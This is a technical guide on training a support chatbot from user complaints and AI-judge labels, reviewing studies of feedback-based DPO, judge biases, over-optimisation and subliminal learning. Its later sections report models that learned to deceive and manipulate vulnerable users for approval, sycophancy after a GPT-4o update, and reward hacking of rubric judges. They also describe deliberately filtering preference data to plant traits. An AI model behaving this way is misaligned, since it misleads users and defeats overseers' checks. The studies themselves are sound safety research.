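Treating logged replies as demonstrations is also risky. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on Qwen3-4B with the replies from about 14,000 logged conversations. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test scored by an AI judge, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many tests, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The appliance firm would face the same problem if it trained a new model to imitate its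 old chatbot.

### Building pairs from complaints

The WildFeedback dataset pairs each reply that drew a complaint with a better one. GPT-4 finds messages from dissatisfied users in WildChat and summarises what they wanted. A model then writes the better reply, which becomes the chosen answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, describe a version that needs no stronger model to write the improved replies. Of 88,920 conversations in WildFeedback, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In 491 conversations, a user complained and was then satisfied with the revised reply. The method uses them like this:

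1. Train with DPO on the 491 cases, with the revised reply as chosen and the original as rejected.
2. For every other complaint, keep the reply that caused it as the rejected answer.
3. Show the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and ask it for a better reply. This becomes the chosen answer.
4. Run DPO for one pass, then repeat step 3 with the updated model.

Two rounds on about 11,000 complaints improved both of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in the main experiments:

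| Test | 7 billion, before | After | 14 billion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, difficult real requests | 48.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 37.7% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 45.3% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 39.7% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

Much of the gain on AlpacaEval came from longer answers. After correction for length, an improvement of about 9 points shrinks to 3 points for the smaller model and just over 1 for the larger. On WildBench, the larger model's answers also became 22% longer.

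The complaints may not have caused the rest of the improvement. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its new replies without seeing the complaint, the WildBench score was 51.0 instead of 51.7. The same method worked on UltraFeedback, which contains AI scores and no user complaints. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better there, at 59.3. None of the comparisons used logged replies that nobody had complained about, which would be the most direct test. The models may have gained mainly from learning to prefer their own answers to those of an older ChatGPT.

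Replies that had satisfied users did not make good training targets either. In the same experiments, a method that used them as the chosen answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds.

Nobody checks in step 3 whether the new reply is better. If the chatbot gave the wrong returns period because it didn't have the policy, asking it to try again may produce another wrong number. The firm should put the policy in the prompt and have a support agent compare the two replies.

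### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid writing a second reply at all. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the original reply. For a conversation *x*, a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ, and the user's next message *o*, the advantage of token *i* is

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

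Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with one extra piece of information.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES or NO". The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first few tokens might score as follows:

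| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 |

The comma gets the largest penalty because the model should have stopped there. Lowering its probability makes the model more likely to end the reply after "YES". The probability of "YES" hardly changes, whereas marking the whole reply as bad would have penalised that correct word too.

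The method doesn't need a classifier to decide whether a message is feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked an unrelated multiplication question, the advantages were close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from that exchange. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages.

The team trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies followed by another user message. The results for the two Qwen3 models were:

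| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, but only slightly. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval, but its maths and coding score fell by 1.2. The team chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have helped that model's results. Two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly improved by less than 2 points.

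The gains were smaller with 14,000 random WildChat conversations, unfiltered for feedback. Qwen3-8B's scores rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, but its score on maths and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore tolerates irrelevant messages, but a firm would still benefit from selecting conversations that contain corrections.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, where they tested the method on feedback from simulated users and averaged over five runs. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of the larger Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 48.7.

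All of this depends on the customer being right. If a customer wrongly insists that the returns period is 30 days, and the model tends to accept customers' claims, the correct number in the model's answer of "14 days" gets a negative advantage. Including the policy in the training prompt should reduce this risk, because it gives the model evidence against the customer's claim. It is still better to leave customer messages that contradict the policy out of the training data.

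### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to know what a user complained about, beyond knowing that the reply failed. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from the original request alone or after reading the complaint as well. They then ran SFT on 20,000 of the new replies. With WildChat data, the results were:

| Training replies | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, harder questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, harder questions |
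|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The short questions come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and the harder ones from WildBench. Of the three methods, using the complaints scored best on the short questions but worst on the harder ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model.

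One possible explanation is that complaints reveal wishes the user had not stated. A model trained on them learns to guess at such wishes, which may help with a vague request but can hurt when the request is long and precise. For example, guessing might help a customer who asks only "returns?", but one who asks for the refund on two named items needs an answer to exactly that request.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback looks unhelpful because AI judges fail to recognise the improvement it produces. They took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real chats and had a model revise each reply, once with the feedback and once without it. One judge was given the feedback and decided whether each revision addressed it. Another compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

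| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |

Some of these preferences could be reasonable, since both revisions may have fixed the problem. But even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

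The fix rates for real chats are weak evidence that the replies became better. "Fixed" means that a revision addressed what the user said, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the complaint. A reply that gives in to a mistaken customer could count as fixed. When people checked 63 of these verdicts, their agreement with the AI judge was poor (kappa 0.24).

It is also unsurprising that the comparing judge often chose the other revision. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, a judge given only the original request has no basis for preferring the vegan recipe.

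A test with artificial errors gives better evidence of a fault in the judge. The researchers had a model insert one mistake into a good answer to a difficult technical question, for example by swapping cause and effect or naming the wrong software library. Giving Gemini a simulated user's correction raised its fix rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and here people agreed well with the AI verdicts (kappa 0.81). When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge comparing the two revisions chose it 54.6% of the time.

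When the original and the damaged version differed only in the mistake, the same judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It seems to have missed mistakes when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback more often changed only the style, so a polished wrong answer could beat a plainer correct one.

For the appliance firm, this is a reason to give an AI judge the customer's complaint as well as the returns policy, though that may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with LMSYS chats, a reward model scored the reply written using the complaint higher than the one written from scratch only 19% of the time. Adding the complaint to the model's input raised the figure to 48%, still no better than even.

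Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised existing replies without training a model on them, so their results do not overturn the training results. A complaint can clearly help repair the reply that caused it, but there is much less evidence that training on the complaint improves replies to other customers. If several customers correct the chatbot about the same product, the firm should first check whether the retrieval system has the right document.

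### Feedback that doesn't apply to everyone

A valid request from one user may not suit others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini judge which feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. The fix rates for real chats were therefore measured on feedback that had passed this filter.

Li and colleagues sort feedback more finely, by breaking each message into separate points and comparing each with the original request. Suppose a customer asks for a two-sentence summary of the returns policy and gets five sentences with the wrong deadline. The customer's next message might contain three kinds of point:

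- "It's 14 days, and I said two sentences" states requirements that any correct reply must meet.
- "Put the deadline in bold" is an optional preference.
- "Do you sell toasters?" is a new request.

In real chats, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points as requirements, 43% as preferences and 38% as unusable for training.

The method trains one set of LoRA weights on the requirements, to make them the model's normal behaviour. A second set applies optional preferences only to replies they suit, and leaves most replies unchanged. On 15,000 real examples, the two sets together raised Ministral3-14B's IFEval score by 3.8 points. Using the same weights for both requirements and preferences reduced that gain by about 2 points. On held-out requests from real users, the gain was only about 1 point.

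This sorting matters more with real users than with simulated ones. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% of tasks with real users. Simulated users tend to say clearly what is wrong, so a method that works well with them may do much worse with customers who give unclear feedback such as "??".

Some preferences are specific to one user and should affect only the replies that user gets. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts replies to each user without changing the model's weights. The method measures how the model's internal activity changes when a user asks for a revision, averages the change over several conversations, and adds it when the model answers that user again. With 40 simulated users, the best version gained 241 Elo points over the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.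 Most customers contact a kettle shop too rarely for this method to work, and the chatbot can usually follow a request for shorter replies for the rest of the chat without it.

### When approval rewards the wrong behaviour

A model trained on approval learns whatever makes people approve, including flattery and false promises. Suppose the appliance firm's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can return a kettle after 25 days. She thanks it and leaves, and the log records a success. When the warehouse later refuses the kettle, she complains to a different department.

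Engagement can be an even worse target than thanks. In an early experiment, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million user messages to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They trained small classifiers to predict how a user would react, had BlenderBot write 20 possible replies, and chose the one with the highest predicted score. Crowd workers compared these replies with BlenderBot's normal ones:

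| Reaction the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes again | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made a chatbot more controversial and didn't make people prefer it. A provocative reply may keep a conversation going because the user wants to argue. Joyful reactions were a better target for a social chatbot, but in customer support they could reward a chatbot for promising to accept a late return.

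The best-known failure of this kind involved explicit ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more flattering and agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in offline tests and a small user trial, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

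Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned harmful ways to win approval, such as claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another AI model sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

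Average scores can easily hide such targeting. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users. Overall approval rises by only 0.8 points, and a random check of 300 chats would include about six of these users. The simulated users were probably easier to exploit than real customers, but the incentive is the same whenever the firm rewards only approval. The firm should check that a reply follows its policies before counting a customer's thanks as positive feedback.

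### How much traffic it takes

If the appliance firm's customers behave like the users in WildFeedback, its 200 chats a day will supply 300 examples at roughly these rates:

| Type of example | Share of chats | Examples a day | Time to collect 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint | 12% | 24 | 13 days |
| A complaint that applies to customers in general | 6% | 11 or 12 | 26 days |
| A complaint followed by a reply that satisfied the customer | 0.55% | 1 | 9 months |

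The second row is only a rough guide because it assumes one usable point per complaint and combines rates from two different sets of chats. At 24 complaints a day, matching the 11,000 used in *DRIFT* would take about 15 months. By then the firm's products and policies may have changed.

Far fewer examples can be enough when the feedback is consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on messages from one simulated user who wanted short, casual replies. After 50 exchanges, its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. The simulated user's preferences stayed the same throughout that test, and the same AI model played the user and judged the replies. Hundreds of real customers would send much more varied messages.

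Products with very heavy use can rely on much simpler signals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes one in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The post illustrates the reward with 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

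0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects data on it and retrains, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs on-policy data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

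A support chatbot has no comparable signal. A programmer can often tell at once whether a short suggestion is right, but a customer may find out two weeks later that the chatbot gave them the wrong returns period. The firm also has too little traffic to keep releasing new versions and measuring each one.

### Who is missing from the log

Complaints come from customers who noticed a problem, thought it worth mentioning and stayed long enough to write. Suppose the chatbot fails 100 customers who ask about deliveries and 100 who ask about a faulty oven. If 30% of the delivery customers complain in the chat, but only 5% of the oven customers do because the rest phone the firm, the log will contain 30 delivery complaints and 5 oven complaints. Training on complaints would concentrate on deliveries, although the chatbot fails equally often on both.

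Public logs also have gaps, and their users don't closely resemble people seeking help with a broken toaster. People used WildChat's free service in exchange for sharing their conversations, and many LMSYS users came to test chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only English conversations.

The firm can look for the missing failures by having a support agent read 50 random chats in which the customer left without comment. At a minute per chat, this costs about $33. The firm can also match chat records with later phone calls and returns, which would reveal some of the customers who thanked the chatbot for a wrong answer.

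### Consent and privacy

A firm that can use a customer's question to answer it may not be allowed to train a model on it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data, and it can't freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. Rules differ between countries and change, so the firm should get advice on the ones that apply to its customers.

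The safest approach for a small firm is to ask customers for consent before the chat begins, explain in plain words that it may use the conversation to train its chatbot, and give those who decline the same help. A notice added now doesn't provide consent to use earlier conversations.

Removing personal details before training reduces the harm if the model repeats something from a chat. It may not make the data anonymous, because an unusual story can identify someone without a name. The firm should keep a list of the chats used to train each version of the model, so that if a customer withdraws consent or asks for deletion, it can remove the chat, delete the old LoRA weights and train again.

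## What a model picks up from an AI judge

Complaints arrive slowly, so the appliance firm will probably get most of its preference labels from an AI judge. The chatbot can then learn the judge's repeated mistakes, and training can make them more pronounced than they are in the labels.

### Length, lists and confidence

AI judges differ a lot in how strongly they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 in favour of the longer answer. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one 88 to 100% of the time. These are older models, so the firm should run a similar check on whichever judge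 it uses.

Good instructions may reduce the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that padding an answer barely changed its score when judges had a detailed rubric (a list of written criteria), while factual errors lowered the score sharply.

Models trained on a judge's labels take on its habits. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained using a simple rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer. GPT-4o looked neutral about length in the other test, so a neutral result on test pairs doesn't guarantee a neutral effect in training.

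A reward model can learn to favour certain formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model preferred answers with lists 51% of the time, and 77.5% of the time after researchers added list-favouring examples amounting to 0.7% of the training data. Models also pick up overconfidence from reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, and that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence.

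The judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is less harmful. The chatbot's training data doesn't include the order, so the bias only adds random noise unless the firm always puts one model's drafts first.

### Why training can exaggerate a slight preference

Suppose a judge picks the reply with a cheerful sign-off in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. The best possible model under the DPO formula multiplies the odds of a sign-off by exp(0.405 ÷ β). If half the chatbot's replies had a sign-off before training, the share afterwards would be:

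| β | Replies with a sign-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At the theoretical optimum, the chatbot matches the judge's proportions when β = 1, but lowering β to 0.1 turns a slight preference into something the chatbot does almost every time. A short run stops well before this optimum, which is one reason small runs are safer.

Human labels have the same fault when annotators share a preference. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) simulated 60 annotators who tended to prefer answers signed with certain kinds of names. DPO raised the model's chance of using a favoured name from 50% to 96%. Real annotators in a public dataset favoured longer answers, and DPO made the model's answers longer.

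Their remedy adds a term to the DPO loss for a trait that the team names in advance:

L = −log σ(m + θ × g)

Here *m* is the usual DPO quantity, β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)]. The variable *g* is 1 if only the chosen answer has the trait, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates θ, the strength of the annotators' taste for the trait.

Suppose θ is 1, so annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a push of 0.50. With the extra term, the push starts at 0.27 if the longer answer won and 0.73 if it lost. Since the longer answer wins 73% of the time, the pushes for and against length cancel out.

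The remedy removed 81 to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names, which would leave the model using them 52 to 59% of the time. With the real annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening. Judged quality did not fall in either case. Unlike the correction by Xia and colleagues, the remedy needs no trusted labels, but it can only remove a trait that someone has thought to specify.

The firm could also balance its pairs by hand. Suppose the longer draft wins 1,300 of 2,000 AI-labelled pairs, but support staff prefer the longer draft only half the time. The firm can randomly discard 600 of the pairs that the longer draft won, which wastes about $6 of labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead added training pairs that contrasted answers on traits such as length, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and this brought reward models closer to human preferences.

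### Removing one habit can strengthen another

A model trained with a length penalty can still learn other ways to raise its score from the judge. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama instruction-tuned model with GRPO and a reward model. Without a length penalty, the model's stated confidence and accuracy didn't change. With a penalty, its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got fewer open trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

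The team also reviewed 30 published remedies for biased preferences and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Most such checks use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking what the model writes after training, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as the trait the remedy targets.

The appliance firm could therefore succeed in shortening its chatbot's replies but also make the chatbot state the wrong returns period more firmly. The risk is probably smaller with DPO on a few hundred fixed pairs, because the model doesn't keep producing new answers for the judge to reward.

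### When the score rises and the replies get worse

A judge's score is useful early in training because better replies usually score higher. Further training increasingly rewards replies that the judge overrates. Past some point, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with an artificial source of truth. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold model. When the language model wrote *n* answers and the smaller reward model picked the best, the gold score followed

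R = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d × (a − b × log d). With invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best answer gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True improvement |
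|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a firm that picks the best of 4 or 16 drafts is far from the peak. With a worse reward model, the peak would come sooner.

In the same experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times didn't help. A firm with a few hundred comparisons should therefore use an off-the-shelf judge. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early.

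DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's own. Runs with a low β often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

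People labeled that dataset, so switching from an AI judge to human annotators doesn't remove the risk. The dataset holds tens of thousands of comparisons, and training on even a quarter of it is a much longer run than training on 300 pairs. The firm can protect itself cheaply by saving several versions of the model during training and comparing their replies.

### Current judges and written criteria

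Many teams now have a judge mark each answer against a rubric and use the marks as the reward in GRPO. Models still learn to exploit the rubric, though its specific criteria look harder to exploit than a single overall score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then checked the marks. The table gives the medical results:

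| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three checking models before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly earned marks that all three rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |

In about a third of the wrong marks, a criterion required two things and the judge passed a reply that met only one. If the appliance firm's rubric requires the returns deadline and who pays the postage, for example, a reply that gives only the deadline might still pass. Splitting such a criterion in two is an easy precaution.

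A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The rubric probably explains much of this. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. A support style guide often has the same imbalance, with instructions to greet the customer, apologise, explain the policy and offer more help. The firm should add criteria such as "makes no promise that the policy doesn't support", although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

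In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a judge to see how a model finds them. In one run, Qwen3-4B received a bonus whenever its answer praised itself. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

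The model learned to exploit some of the judge's faults much faster than others. On an instruction-following dataset, it began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116, and a bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words tended to appear in good answers and self-praise in bad ones, so learning to give better answers led the model to the words first. In two of the eight set-ups, the model never learned to exploit the fault. A short run is therefore most likely to be affected by faults that reward features common in good replies, such as thoroughness, which can turn into padding.

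Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a remedy that hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a trick that satisfies any one of them. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check quality:

| | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
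| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

On the medical questions, the full-rubric model peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Hiding criteria slowed the decline, but stopping at the peak would have helped far more. On science, the full-rubric model's best score was 10 points higher than the later average of the model trained with hidden criteria. Finding the peak requires a second judge that isn't used in training. The one in this experiment cost 20 times as much per token, so the team ran it only every 20 steps.

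These runs lasted hundreds of steps, and the model wrote fresh answers at each one. The appliance firm's three passes over 300 pairs, in batches of 16, make about 57 updates. DPO on fixed pairs also can't reward a trick that none of the drafts contains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a trait from a teacher even when the training data have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

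1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. Software removes any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. The student, which has never seen the instruction about cats, goes through SFT on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

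A trait usually passes from teacher to student only when both start from the same model. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it writes, and learning to reproduce those numbers moves a student with the same starting weights towards the same trait. Training on those numbers affects a different model differently.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. That fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training. These results offer the appliance firm little reassurance, because it would probably use LoRA and keep the same standing instructions after training.

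The firm's judge would only choose between drafts, which leaves much less room for a hidden signal. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can carry one. An ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, told that it loved a certain animal, served as the judge. The researchers labelled the list whose probability this instruction raised most as chosen and the one it raised least as rejected. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another with the labels reversed. The model trained on the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the other did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect.

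A judge that picked the better of two lists, as the firm's judge would, didn't reliably pass on its trait. The figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preferences mostly moved in the wrong direction. A judge with a trait trained into its weights gave mixed results.

Scores in reinforcement learning can also pass a trait from the judge to the student. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write made-up syllables or numbers and rewarded each text with the probability that a judge with a favourite animal gave it. The student moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The changes were tiny, at about 2 to 18% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Only two set-ups showed any sign that the student named a different animal when asked.

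The same team tried judges told to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's preferences shifted in seven of 12 set-ups and its answers changed in four, although some shifts went against the judge's preference. This is more worrying than a shift in preference for sloths, but these judges also scored texts by probability rather than by written criteria.

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any set-up with such a judge, or in any of those they tried with larger judges. If the firm trains a Qwen model, it could use a judge from another developer.

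That precaution doesn't cover ready-made datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing preference pairs by how well they fit a hidden instruction and keeps only the best matches. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the trait described in the instruction in the student models, including four unrelated to the scoring model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same method to public datasets, with an instruction to love owls. Such careful filtering is unlikely to happen by accident, but someone could do it deliberately, which is a reason to avoid filtered preference data from unknown sources.

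Human annotators share no weights with the chatbot, so their labels don't carry a closely similar risk. They can still pass on tastes that nobody meant to teach, as the experiment with signatures showed.

### Loss of variety

Training a model towards the answers a judge prefers also makes its answers more alike. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the full rubric ended up writing from a few templates, while the model trained with criteria hidden gave more varied answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that DPO may also reduce variety, whether the labels come from people or an AI judge.

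A kettle shop's customers may not mind the loss of variety, since each sees only one conversation. The loss is more serious if the firm plans another round of training, because a judge has nothing useful to compare when all four drafts of a reply are nearly identical.

Model collapse is a more extreme loss of variety that can occur when each new model trains on the previous model's output. Rare kinds of answer sometimes fail to appear in a batch, and the next model can't learn what isn't there. A simple calculation gives a sense of the speed. Measure variety as the chance that two random replies open differently, and suppose each model exactly copies the proportions in its training set. If every round replaces the old data with *n* new replies from the model, variety shrinks on average by a factor of

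1 − 1 ÷ n

With 300 replies, the loss is about 3% after ten rounds and nearly half after 200. If the firm instead keeps the original replies and adds each new batch to them, the loss in round *k* is about 1 ÷ (n × k²), counting the original set as round one. The total loss never exceeds about 0.2%, however many rounds follow, so keeping the original data prevents nearly all of this kind of collapse.

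A judge makes the narrowing much faster. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's drafts offer a discount, and the judge always picks such a draft when it sees one among four. The firm runs SFT on the winners, then repeats the process:

| Share of replies that offer a discount | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on the winners | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Half winners, half original replies | 10% | 22% | 37% | 47% |

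With half the original data in every round, the share levels off at about 52%, so the original replies limit the damage but don't correct the judge's bias. The firm would see the same pattern if its support staff picked the winners and shared a preference for discounts. These figures come from simple arithmetic, not an experiment on real chatbots, which would also make copying errors.

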